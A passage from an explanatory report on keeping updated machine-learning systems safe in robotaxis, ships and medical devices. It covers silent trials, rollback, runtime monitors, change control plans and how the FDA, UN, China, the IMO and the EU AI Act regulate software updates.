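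Encounters with other vessels are a more practical unit, because a ship on a busy route may have dozens of them on one voyage. The operator could let the software recommend a manoeuvre in each encounter while the crew steers, compare its recommendations with what the crew did, and test each new version on all the recorded encounters. But the other vessels in those recordings reacted to the crew, so the recordings can't show how they would have responded to the software. Those responses matter most in a crowded strait. The accident record of a supervised ship also reflects the software and the crew together, and may look good mainly because the crew overruled bad advice.

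## Technical means of keeping change within limits

A developer can test a new version carefully and still misjudge how it will behave in traffic, so engineers also limit the harm a bad version can do. Some measures screen updates between the collection of new data and full release. Others run alongside the model for as long as it is in use.

### From new data to full release

Checks on an update start with its data. A program can reject implausible values, such as a heart rate of 300, compare each batch with earlier ones, and look for missing fields. People can relabel a sample to see how often the labels are wrong. These checks stop gross errors with little effort but do little against plausible ones, such as the stream of readings of 95 that an attacker might feed the heart monitor. They also have to continue after release. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible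 AI in MLOps and ML Production*, point out that a model's performance can decline while the usual measures of computer health, such as processor load and memory use, stay normal.

Next, the developer tests the retrained model offline against the old version. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo runs a candidate release through a set of simulated scenarios for the area where the cars will drive, and adds up the collisions and the risk of serious injury. Before driverless operation starts in an area, engineers also compare simulated results with test-track results from the same software. Experts then make the final decision based on all the results, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). Other developers automate part of this step. Nirujan and colleagues describe release systems that block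 an update if it misses a safety threshold or if nobody can verify its origin.

A version that passes can then go into shadow running, where it processes live inputs but nobody acts on its outputs. Hospitals call this a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that failed at this stage. The model estimates from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney has a blockage that will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on test images from its original dataset, but 0.50, no better than guessing, in a silent trial on 523 kidneys. It classed every kidney as blocked, so it caught all 136 real cases and was wrong about the other 387.

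The researchers first suspected a difference in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the blockage on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. Then they noticed that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones PNG files. When they saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. After retraining on both sets of images, the model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial, although it still flagged nearly half of the kidneys without a blockage. A check on file formats might have caught the problem earlier, but only if someone had anticipated that the format could matter.

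Smaller drops in performance seem to be normal. *DEPLOYR* reports that twelve models predicting laboratory results generally had AUCs several percentage points lower in a silent trial than in tests on old records. One possible reason is that some data found in old records are not yet available when a live model has to make its prediction. A silent trial also shows how many alerts a ward would get, as *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes, which helps the hospital choose a cut-off.

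Shadow running is used in practice, but its quality varies. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for them. Nearly all the evaluations reported measures such as the AUC, but far fewer described how the outputs were checked against the patients' actual conditions.

Shadow running, like a replay of recorded encounters, can't show how people would respond to the new version. If the old version is still raising alerts, its effects remain in the data. In the invented hospital where alerts halve the number of deteriorations, a shadow version that put the risk at 10 percent would look perfectly calibrated, even though the risk without alerts is 20 percent. In a car, the shadow planner may decide to brake while the real car drives on. It then faces a situation that its own decision would have prevented.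 Engineers can therefore use shadow running to compare single decisions, but not whole manoeuvres.

Staged release puts a new version into use in only a few cars or wards at first. Suppose a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis drives 4 million miles a week and 1 percent of the cars get the update. Those 40 cars drive 40,000 miles in the first week. A fault that occurs on average once in 10,000 miles would show up about four times, with about a 2 percent chance of not appearing at all. A fault that occurs once in a million miles would have a 96 percent chance of not appearing. A first stage in July would also reveal little about how the update handles school buses, because few of them run during the summer holidays.

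Rollback, the return to the previous version, limits the damage from a fault that appears after release. On 23 October 2021 Tesla sent version 10.3 of its driver-assistance software to 11,704 cars in its public test programme, according to The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update*. Drivers complained of false collision warnings, and Tesla went back to version 10.2 less than a day after the release (Insurance Journal, 2021). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846*, a software communication error could also set off the emergency brake for no reason. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that no company can test every hardware configuration in-house under all conditions. He is probably right, and this is a reason to start with far fewer than 11,704 cars on public roads.

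Rolling back an update restores any faults the update had fixed, and it works only if the old version is still compatible with the current maps, sensors and other software. If bad training data caused the fault that prompted the rollback, someone has to delete those data too, or the next retraining will repeat the fault. A system that learns continually can be rolled back only if it has saved earlier copies of its parameters.

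### A simple controller that can take over

A runtime monitor watches the system in operation and triggers a safe response when a limit is crossed. In the simplex design, the monitor switches to a second controller, which is much less capable than the learned one but simple enough for engineers to prove what it will do under stated conditions. The learned controller drives as long as the monitor finds that the simple one could still bring the car to safety. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this switching from shielding, in which the monitor blocks or alters a single dangerous action and leaves the learned controller in charge.

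A check on braking distance illustrates the logic. Suppose a car is travelling at $v = 15$ m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The monitor runs every $T = 0.1$ seconds, the brakes take $\tau = 0.3$ seconds to respond, and they then slow the car at $b = 6$ m/s². The monitor can't assume that the learned planner will behave sensibly until the next check, so it allows for the strongest acceleration the car is capable of, say $a = 3$ m/s². The car's speed could then be $v' = v + aT = 15.3$ m/s, and the distance it needs is

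$$d = \frac{v+v'}{2}\,T + v'\tau + \frac{v'^2}{2b} = 1.5 + 4.6 + 19.5 = 25.6 \text{ m}$$

If the obstacle is 30 metres away, the planner stays in control. If it is less than 25.6 metres away, the simple controller brakes regardless of the planner's output. A real design would add a margin for measurement error.

This is attractive for a system that changes, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the planner. Even if an update made the planner accelerate towards every obstacle, the car would still stop in time. Zheng and colleagues argue that after an update to one learned component, engineers may not have to verify the whole system again if they can show that the new component meets the same requirements at its boundaries with the other parts.

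The guarantee does depend on the other numbers. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 3.5 m/s², the car needs 39.5 metres to stop. If the monitor is still set for a dry road and waits until the obstacle is 25.6 metres away, the car hits it at about 36 km/h. A monitor always set for a wet road would avoid this, but it would often interrupt safe driving on dry days. The monitor also has to detect the obstacle. If it takes its list of objects from the same neural network as the planner, both will miss any pedestrian the network misses, so a separate sensor such as radar is very useful.

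At sea, the same kind of check works on a scale of minutes. In the crossing encounter from the first section, two ships at 12 knots will collide in fifteen minutes if neither turns. Suppose they must pass at least one mile apart and the simple controller can make only one manoeuvre, a turn of 60 degrees to starboard. If each ship is $k$ miles from the collision point, an immediate turn gives a passing distance of about $0.71k$ miles. The controller has to turn before $k$ falls below 1.4, about seven minutes before the collision. A large ship turns slowly, so it must start earlier than that, but there is still time to warn a person first.

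Some limits are hard to monitor. Zheng and colleagues mention properties that depend on hidden states, future behaviour, or information that is missing during operation. A car can measure the distance to a police officer, but not whether the officer still expects it to wait. When a sepsis program gives no alert for a patient, it can't check at the time whether that patient has sepsis.

The protective software can also fail. In Tesla's case, the update caused false alarms in the functions meant to prevent collisions. A developer who changes the monitor with every release can't argue that the monitor is the fixed part of the system.

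### Unfamiliar inputs and false alarms

A monitor can also look for inputs unlike those in the training data. One method uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and then reconstruct it. It reconstructs unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones, so a large difference between the original and the reconstruction is a warning sign. In the Navy's experiments with rotated digits, Goodman and colleagues trained an autoencoder on digits at 0 to 10 degrees and found that the reconstruction error tended to increase as the digits turned further from that range. In their design, the system can respond to signs of trouble by notifying its users, starting retraining, or shutting down.

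Such a detector can miss an unfamiliar input, or it can raise an alarm about an ordinary one. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of error and increases the second. For rare hazards, even a low rate of false alarms is a problem. Suppose that one scene in 10,000 contains an unfamiliar hazard $H$, and that the detector raises an alarm $A$ in 95 percent of those scenes and in 1 percent of the others. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

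$$P(H|A) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0094$$

In a million scenes containing 100 hazards, the detector catches 95 of the hazards and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. For half of its alarms to be real, it would have to catch as many hazards while raising false alarms in fewer than one in 10,000 ordinary scenes.

A second detector can help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 47 percent of the alarms on which both agreed would be real, and together they would still catch 90 percent of the hazards. But two detectors that use the same camera will often make the same mistakes, such as mistaking low sun on a wet road for an obstacle, so the gain is probably much smaller.

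The response to a single alarm therefore has to be mild. Braking hard 9,999 times would cause crashes, while a robotaxi that slowed down slightly each time would annoy its passengers. Familiar inputs can also be dangerous. Waymo's cars had presumably seen many school buses before an update made them drive past the stop arms.

### Safe states

The simple controller has to bring the system into a safe state. Zheng and colleagues list emergency braking, restricted speed and, for a drone, hovering among the options. How safe each option is depends on the surroundings.

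A car can stop within seconds, but stopping in a freeway lane risks a rear-end collision, and stopping in a narrow street may block an ambulance. Pulling over is usually better, but it is much harder to verify than braking because the car must find a free space and steer into it, possibly using the same perception software that has just become suspect.

A ship has no equivalent of a car's emergency stop. If it loses speed evenly from 12 knots over ten minutes, it covers another mile before it stops. Once stopped, it can barely steer, and a two-knot current could carry it onto a shoal a mile away in half an hour. In open water it may be safest to slow down and hold a steady course. Near a coast the ship may have to anchor, and in a narrow channel it may have to keep going while a remote operations centre takes over. Having to choose between these options makes the controller more complex and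 harder to verify.

A clinical support system can stop producing output. On the imaginary ward from the first section, the sepsis model catches 51 of 70 cases. If it stops, nurses who have come to rely on its alerts may notice some of those patients later than they would have if the hospital had never bought it. A screen without alerts also looks the same whether the software is off or no patient is at risk, so the system should show clearly that it has stopped. Stopping the insulin pump would be dangerous in itself because the patient still needs insulin, so its safe state is more likely to be a preset background dose.

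### Safety cases that follow the operational data

A safety case is an assurance case about safety, and developers traditionally write it before release. For about a decade, researchers have worked on versions that change as operational data come in.

An early framework, which Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, tested in simulation, estimates risk while the system is running. It uses bow-tie diagrams, which show how a threat can lead to an accident and which barriers might stop it. If the threat occurs at a rate $R_1$ and barrier $i$ works with probability $P_i$ in the current conditions, the accident rate is

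$$R_2 = R_1 \prod_i (1 - P_i)$$

Suppose a vehicle meets two obstacles an hour, its learned controller avoids 99 percent of them, and an emergency brake prevents 90 percent of the remaining collisions. The vehicle would then have 0.002 collisions an hour, or one every 500 hours. If rain lowers the two percentages to 95 and 70, the rate rises to 0.03 an hour, or one collision about every 33 hours, and the system could slow down in response.

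In 600 simulated car runs, the risk estimates correlated strongly with the collisions that followed, and each estimate added only 0.3 milliseconds to the monitors' computing time. There are also preliminary results for a simulated underwater vehicle. The formula assumes that the barriers fail independently. If fog stopped both the controller and the emergency brake from detecting obstacles, this assumption would be false and the true risk would be higher than the estimate.

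*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes how to update confidence in a single claim in the safety case, that the software detects construction cones reliably. In tests, the software had found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The monitor then looks at windows of ten camera frames and counts a frame as bad if the software misses at least half of the nearby cones. A window with $r$ good and $s$ bad frames gives a belief in the claim of $r/(r+s+2)$ and a disbelief of $s/(r+s+2)$, and the remainder is uncertainty. Two bad frames in ten give a belief of 0.67 and a disbelief of 0.17.

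If the system added those ten frames to the 2,440 test results, its confidence in the claim would barely fall, from 0.956 to 0.955. Herd and colleagues want a violation to have a prompt effect, so their rule raises confidence gradually after good windows and cuts it immediately after a violation. The rule deliberately departs from ordinary Bayesian updating, so its result should not be read as an accident rate. A larger problem is that the monitor needs the true number of cones. The simulator supplies this number, but a car that has missed a row of cones on a real freeway has no such count to check against.

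Other recent proposals deal with the safety argument as a whole. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats field data as the main source for revisions, which violations of safety indicators could trigger. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies conservative Bayesian inference to a car that stays in the same city while the seasons change, to assess how far its earlier miles still count as evidence. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) adds an analysis of what each change affects and was tried out in a case study on the end-to-end driving software of Wayve, a British company. The researchers use Excel templates to organise the argument, which can have more than 150 parts. The case study covers a real product, but organising an argument is a smaller achievement than keeping it correct with live data.

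*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes the closest hospital example. An NHS project ran chest X-ray software on real patients in shadow mode, before it influenced any care, and used the results to prepare a clinical safety case. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found only 18 studies of clinical AI after development that met its criteria, and few of these monitored a system in live use. Its search did not systematically cover manufacturers' documents, so companies may be doing more than they publish. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies from several industries and also found many prototypes but fewer tests in realistic operation.

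Continuously updated safety cases do not yet have the practical track record of shadow running and rollback. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists some of the obstacles to continuous updating, including the volume of operational data, the difficulty of revising an argument automatically, and the lack of common standards.

### Hazards that nobody specified

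A monitor guards only against hazards that someone has thought of. Hartsell and colleagues, for example, assume that the developers have identified every class of hazard before they draw the first diagram. A collision monitor would have missed Waymo's school-bus fault because the cars didn't hit anything.

A general limit can cover many hazards at once. A braking-distance check, for example, works for a pedestrian, a fallen crate or a mattress without having to identify which is ahead. *AI + Safety* (Agrell, Hafver and Pedersen, 2018), a position paper from the ship classification company DNV, argues for using knowledge of physics in this way because rare disasters leave too little data to learn from, while the laws of physics still hold in situations that nobody has recorded. Physical limits work well for collisions but help much less with rules that people have made. A car can pass a stopped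 school bus slowly and at a reasonable distance and still endanger a child who is about to cross.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs don't need a list of hazards either, but they raise false alarms as a result. Developers can also add each new hazard to the monitor once it has occurred somewhere. This suits fleets, because an update after one car's near miss can protect thousands of others within days. But the first occurrence may cause harm, and someone still has to recognise it as a hazard.

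These replies are more convincing for cars and ships than for hospitals. An insulin pump has a dose limit that a monitor can enforce, but no law of physics determines when a sepsis score is too low. A hospital that updates such a model has to rely mostly on silent trials, a cautious release, and clinicians who would notice a sick patient without an alert.

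## The rules for changing an approved system

Regulators have traditionally examined a product once and expected every copy sold afterwards to match it. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for medical devices. Hospitals must use a device in the form the regulator approved, so a model that retrained itself on the ward would no longer be approved.

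Makers of ordinary devices change their products too. By the end of 2024 the FDA had approved 1,678 devices through its most demanding route, and their makers had filed 53,315 supplements for later changes, about 32 per device. Learned software adds more changes because a maker can retrain it every month.

Regulators can handle changes to an approved system in three ways. They can approve each significant change before its release, approve a plan and let the maker carry out any change that fits it, or let the maker change the product freely and hold the maker responsible for defects.

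Suppose a company can improve its sepsis model every three months and a regulator needs six months to review a change. If every change needs approval, hospitals always run a model at least six months out of date, and a correction for a dangerous fault may wait as long as a minor improvement. With an approved plan, the company could release a new version after perhaps two weeks of testing, but only if somebody foresaw that kind of change. If the company is only held responsible for defects, it could release the correction the same day, but it could also release a faulty version that quickly.

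Relying on defects also requires somebody to notice them. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus leaves a video and a traffic citation, but when the share of cases a sepsis model catches falls from 72 to 65 percent, there is no single event to report. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reports on 823 AI devices in the FDA's database of adverse events. The review found the database insufficient for judging whether such devices are safe and effective, partly because gradual drift does not count as an adverse event. Medical regulators therefore have a stronger reason than road regulators to check changes in advance.

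### Plans for changing a medical device

In the United States, the maker of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with the device. If the FDA authorizes both, the maker can later make the planned changes without a new submission. Carvalho and colleagues describe the three parts of a plan:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also specifies whether the change happens automatically or by hand, and whether all copies change in the same way or each hospital gets its own version.
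2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect and label data, retrain the model, test it against fixed criteria, deliver the update and inform users.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

For the imaginary sepsis model, the description might allow the maker to retrain the model on data from newer adult patients but not to extend its use to children. The protocol might require a sensitivity of at least 0.70 and a specificity of at least 0.90 on 4,000 patients whose data the maker kept out of training. A retrained model with a sensitivity of 0.69 would fail, and the maker would have to improve it or ask the FDA for a separate review.

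The main strength of a plan is that the maker commits to the criteria before seeing the results. The main weakness is that the criteria may be the wrong ones. In the invented hospital, for example, the update that switches the alerts off would pass under a plan that required good calibration.

Carvalho and colleagues count 15 devices with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) among the 1,016 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by the end of 2024. The low number is unsurprising, since the agency finalized its guidance on these plans only that December. McCarty (2025), in *Advamed AI policy document criticizes FDA's AI PCCP guidance*, reported that AdvaMed, a trade association of device makers, called the guidance "inconsistent with the statutory authority" for the plans.

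### Fibresolve version 2

An update to the program Fibresolve shows how a change plan works in practice. The program analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors find IPF hard to tell from more than 200 other lung diseases, and sometimes have to take a tissue sample surgically. The FDA authorized the first version of Fibresolve and its change plan in 2024.

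*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version. It combines the old network with a new one that also takes in the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If these data are missing, the program uses the first version. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

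| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with IPF whom the program flagged (of 83) | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Other patients whom it did not flag (of 217) | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

Each improvement amounts to three patients. The two versions disagreed on ten of the 300 patients, and the totals imply that the new version corrected eight errors and introduced two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in nine. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues accept that the difference is not statistically significant. They report a p-value of 1.00, but this seems to reflect only that both versions flagged 63 patients, not how often each was right.

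The plan required only evidence that the new version was no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old one, a test of "non-inferiority". For sensitivity, the measured difference was +3.6 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.2 to +9.1. The whole interval lies above −10, so version 2 passed. It also passed for specificity.

Ten points is a generous margin for a program that starts at 41 percent sensitivity. A drop to 31 percent would mean missing about eight more of the 83 patients, roughly a quarter of those version 1 caught. But the plan also required the new version to meet the statistical targets set for the original device, and the researchers tested whether sensitivity was significantly above 30 percent and specificity significantly above 80 percent. If that test covers all 300 patients, a version has to catch at least 33 of the 83, only one fewer than version 1 did. The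 sensitivity target would therefore probably protect patients much better than the 10-point margin.

The research team includes staff of IMVARIA, the company that makes Fibresolve. That is normal for a study of this kind, but nobody independent has repeated the comparison on other patients. Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, as in the paired tests of robotaxi software. But if a company keeps testing new versions on those patients, one may look better by chance. Suppose it builds ten candidates that are all exactly as good as the old version, and each differs from it at random on ten patients. The best-scoring candidate will typically get about five more patients right than the old version, almost as many as the net gain of six here. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that they made a single planned modification, so this probably did not happen,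 but it could if the company tests many later versions on the same 300 people.

The patients' data also date from 2005 to 2018, so they are weak evidence about today's patients and scanners. The update did not help with the hardest cases, IPF patients whose lungs still worked fairly well. Each version caught only 11.8 percent of them.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that comparing versions on known cases is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for every revision. They are probably right for an update this small. The two versions agreed on 97 percent of patients, so a separate study would have been expensive and shown very little.

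### Small losses that add up

A small allowed drop in performance that is harmless in one update can cause harm when repeated over many. Drug researchers call this "bio-creep". A new drug can pass a non-inferiority test despite being slightly worse than the old one, and if it then becomes the standard for the next drug, the losses accumulate. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) studied the same problem for software updates in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*.

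Fibresolve's figures can illustrate the mechanism, though nothing suggests that it has happened to Fibresolve. Suppose a program starts with a sensitivity of 41 percent, and each update lowers it by 3 percentage points. The maker tests each update against the previous version, with the 10-point margin and about the same statistical precision as in the Fibresolve study. Each update then has about an 85 percent chance of passing. There is about a 44 percent chance that five in a row pass, which would reduce sensitivity to 26 percent even though each test correctly found its update to be within the margin.

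If updates are tested against the original version instead, the second such update would be 6 points below the reference and would pass a little less than half the time. The third would be 9 points below and would pass about one time in ten, which is why the fixed floor in Fibresolve's plan matters.

Afdideh and colleagues also built a fixed reference into their monitoring scheme. In one round of their sepsis experiment, the retrained model had a sensitivity of 0.702, which was above the absolute limit but 0.021 below the reference, and the scheme sent the model to clinicians for review. The scheme then approved the next version, even though its sensitivity was lower, at 0.697. The outcome therefore depends on the exact decision rule as well as the reference.

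Repeated attempts remain a problem even with a fixed reference. A candidate that is exactly 10 points worse passes a test at the usual 5 percent level one time in twenty. If a maker tries ten such candidates, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one passes. Feng and colleagues therefore treat the series of updates as one long experiment with a limited allowance for errors. Each test uses up part of the allowance, and a successful update can restore some of it.

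In their simulations, simple approval rules without such a budget regularly led to bio-creep. Rules with a budget kept it under control and still approved most of the useful updates. This result assumes that the patient population stays the same, but a maker most needs to retrain when the population changes. A budget also works only if somebody counts the failed attempts, and a maker has little reason to publish those.

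### Generative AI and the limits of planning

A plan works best when the maker knows what will change, which is difficult to predict for products built on large language models. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The agency stressed that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA had not yet authorized any generative AI device, so the paper concerns possible future products.

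Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains why change plans fit generative AI devices poorly. A maker can easily describe retraining the same network on newer scans, but it can hardly describe an update that its foundation model supplier has not yet designed, or every later adjustment to the prompts, document search and output filters.

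One idea in the paper is to approve a test for the device instead of approving each change to it. Before sale, the device would be tested on benchmark tasks and then checked under real or realistic clinical conditions. The FDA compares this with how doctors qualify, through structured exams and supervised practice. After any change, the maker would repeat the benchmark and compare the results with the original ones.

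This could cover changes that nobody planned, which is an advantage over a PCCP. But a language model accepts any question, so a benchmark covers only a tiny part of what patients and doctors might type. If an update introduces a fault that affects one conversation in 1,000, a benchmark of 1,000 conversations has a 37 percent chance of missing it.

The FDA also asks whether suppliers of foundation models could give it confidential files covering their models' training data, known failures and commitments about updates. Device makers could refer to these files in their own applications. Submitting a file would be voluntary and would not authorize the model for medical use, and the device maker would remain responsible for its product. The commitments about updates may be the most useful, because a device maker can't retest its product after a change it doesn't know about.

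Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. She writes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. She also points out that current quality rules require new checks when a maker changes the design, whereas a generative product can drift without any distinct change. In her view, the paper doesn't address how a maker should first define what such a device must do, so it has no basis for its pass marks.

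Lawyers disagree about whether the FDA could do all this under existing law. Lenz thinks the pre-sale proposals fit existing processes, but those for monitoring may need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the approach as a whole would almost certainly need new legislation. It also notes that the discussion paper no longer uses the FDA's distinction between "locked" and "adaptive" algorithms. This may matter little, because the agency had used those words inconsistently.

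RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the paper's proposal to rate risk by both how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. But the Chamber wants the ratings to guide how much evidence a maker must provide, not to decide automatically which approval route applies. It warns that sharp category lines would lead makers to design around them instead of reducing risk. This is a fair point, even from a business lobby, because a maker could reword "take a second dose" as general dosing information and land in a lower category, although patients would act on it in the same way. The FDA seems aware of this, since it notes that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such an output less directive.

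Similar disagreements had come up before. RAPS reported that in an earlier round of comments, AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing requirements could handle the variable outputs of generative AI, while radiologists wanted the approval routes updated. In a consultation on monitoring AI devices, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that locked models may not need monitoring after sale, according to MedTech Dive. The hospital admission model near Perth is evidence against this, since it got worse without ever changing.

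### Vehicle software

Vehicle regulators differ from one another much more than medical regulators do. In countries that apply the United Nations vehicle regulations, including EU members, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, extends this to software updates, with approval of both the manufacturer's update process and individual changes.

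The authority first certifies the maker's update management system for up to three years. Before each update, the maker must determine whether it affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the maker needs an extension of the approval before release. Otherwise, the maker documents its reasoning and releases the update. An identification number links the software in each car to the approval, so an inspector can check whether they match. If an update sent over the air fails during installation, the car must be able to restore the previous version or reach a safe state. This requirement does not cover an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive badly.

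The difficult step is for the maker to judge what an update affects. This is fairly easy for a new radio menu, but retraining the network that predicts other road users' movements could affect almost every manoeuvre a robotaxi makes. The authority must then either review nearly every release or trust the maker's view that the effect is small. Waymo's engineers presumably did not expect a change to those predictions to affect how their cars waited for school buses.

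The UN's 2026 global regulation on automated driving systems relies more on the maker's own safety argument. The maker must show that it manages safety systematically, present a safety case, pass tests on tracks and real roads, and monitor and report how its vehicles perform in service. This approach suits a changing system better than a single test does, but the quality of the result depends on whether the authority has people who can find the flaws in a safety case.

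The United States has no such approval at the federal level. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which do not test how well an automated system drives. A company can therefore send new driving software to its whole fleet without asking NHTSA. If the company finds a safety defect, it must tell the agency within five working days and repair the vehicles free of charge, which it can do with another update. NHTSA can also investigate on its own initiative and order a recall.

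A maker can send out a correction very quickly under this system, as Waymo did before it even filed its school-bus recall, but people outside the company may first see a new version on public roads. Prior approval might not have prevented the school-bus fault, because an authority's tests could have missed it too. It might have helped more with the corrections, since an outside examiner would at least have asked for evidence that they worked. Some states fill part of the gap. California requires a permit for driverless operation, so it could take Waymo off its freeways when it judged the company's corrections inadequate.

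China has tightened its control of software updates. In February 2025 the industry ministry and the market regulator told carmakers to file over-the-air updates with the authorities before release. If an update changes technical characteristics that affect safety, the maker must first get its product approval amended. If it corrects a defect, the maker must follow the recall procedure, so it can't fix the fault quietly. In April the ministry also told makers to update less often and to test their driver-assistance software fully before release instead of trying it out on customers. A national standard on vehicle software updates, in effect for new models since January 2026, resembles the UN regulation.

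If a fleet gets a new version every 24 weeks instead of every eight, each version drives three times as many miles, so its safety record is more reliable. But ordinary corrections take up to three times as long to reach the cars. Each release also contains more changes, so it is harder to find out which one caused a new problem. Limiting how often a system may be updated therefore makes most sense if urgent corrections are exempt and the maker uses the extra time for testing.

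### The code for autonomous ships

A ship needs approval from its flag state, the country that registers it. Flag states often delegate the technical work to classification societies such as ABS and DNV. Their surveyors inspect the ship every year, and its main safety certificates run for up to five years. This routine suits steel hulls and engines, which wear out gradually, but a neural network that interprets camera images can change completely between two surveys.

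Classification societies already have rules for conventional software. The common requirements of their international association call for documented control of changes to computer systems whose failure could endanger the ship. These requirements work well for tracking who installed which version and who approved it, but a test is needed to establish whether a retrained network still recognises buoys among ice floes.

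The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted its code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code, in May 2026, and states have been able to apply it voluntarily to cargo ships since 1 July. The code is goal-based, so it sets out what a ship must achieve, such as safe navigation, and largely leaves the method to the designer and the flag state. This avoids tying the rules to today's technology, but two flag states could reasonably treat the same retrained network differently. For example, one might accept the owner's test report while the other demands new sea trials.

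The four degrees of autonomy that news reports often associate with the code come from an earlier IMO review of existing conventions, completed in 2021. A degree describes a whole ship, which is awkward because a ship may steer itself in open water, take commands from shore near the coast and have a crew on board in port. The code therefore uses modes of operation, which can differ between functions and change during a voyage. The function is also the more useful unit for a regulator assessing an update, because new collision-avoidance software raises different questions from new engine-monitoring software, even on a ship of the same degree.

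The IMO's timetable is slow by the standards of software:

- In December 2026 the committee was due to work on a framework for an "experience-building phase", in which states collect practical experience with the voluntary code.
- In 2028 it plans to start work on a mandatory version.
- It aims to adopt that version by July 2030, so that it can enter into force on 1 January 2032.

A ship that gets new software once a year would go through five or six versions before the binding rules apply. The delay gives the IMO time to learn from real voyages, but there may be few of them. Even the ten imaginary ships from an earlier section, each making 300 voyages a year, would complete only 4,500 between July 2026 and the start of 2028, far too few to show that serious accidents are rare. The drafters will probably learn more from near misses and times when people had to intervene, if owners report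 them.

### Modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers many sectors with one set of rules. Before a high-risk AI system is sold, it has to undergo a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, such as those on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. After a "substantial modification", the system needs a new assessment.

Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. This definition is hard to apply, and Carvalho and colleagues criticize the Act for not defining "substantial" clearly. Every retraining changes a model's accuracy a little, and the Act gives no figure for how large a change has to be before it affects compliance. The European Commission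 has to issue guidelines on this point.

The exception in Article 43, mentioned earlier, covers planned changes to systems that "continue to learn" after release if the provider described those changes in the technical documentation for the first assessment. This resembles a PCCP, and a provider could probably use much of the same paperwork. But Afdideh and colleagues, writing in October 2026, find no EU procedure equivalent to a PCCP. Medical devices in Europe must also comply with the Medical Devices Regulation, so a change that is acceptable under the AI Act may still need an assessment under that regulation.

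A model that its maker retrains offline and releases in versions may not count as one that "continues to learn", because each version is fixed. This may not matter much, since the general definition already excludes changes that the provider planned in the first assessment. The maker of a product like Fibresolve could therefore argue that a planned update isn't substantial whether or not Article 43 applies.

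The wording matters more for feedback loops. Under Article 15, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that "possibly biased outputs" influence the input for future operations, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. These duties clearly cover the simulated intensive care model whose false predictions of death became self-fulfilling and then entered its training data, at least if the model learns continually.

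The invented hospital is a harder case, because its alerts work and are not biased in any ordinary sense. A sensible regulator would still call this a feedback loop, but a maker could argue that the duty covers only biased outputs, or that a model released in fixed versions does not continue to learn. A narrow reading would exclude offline retraining, the most common form of learning in medicine, even though most of the loops described earlier can affect models retrained this way.

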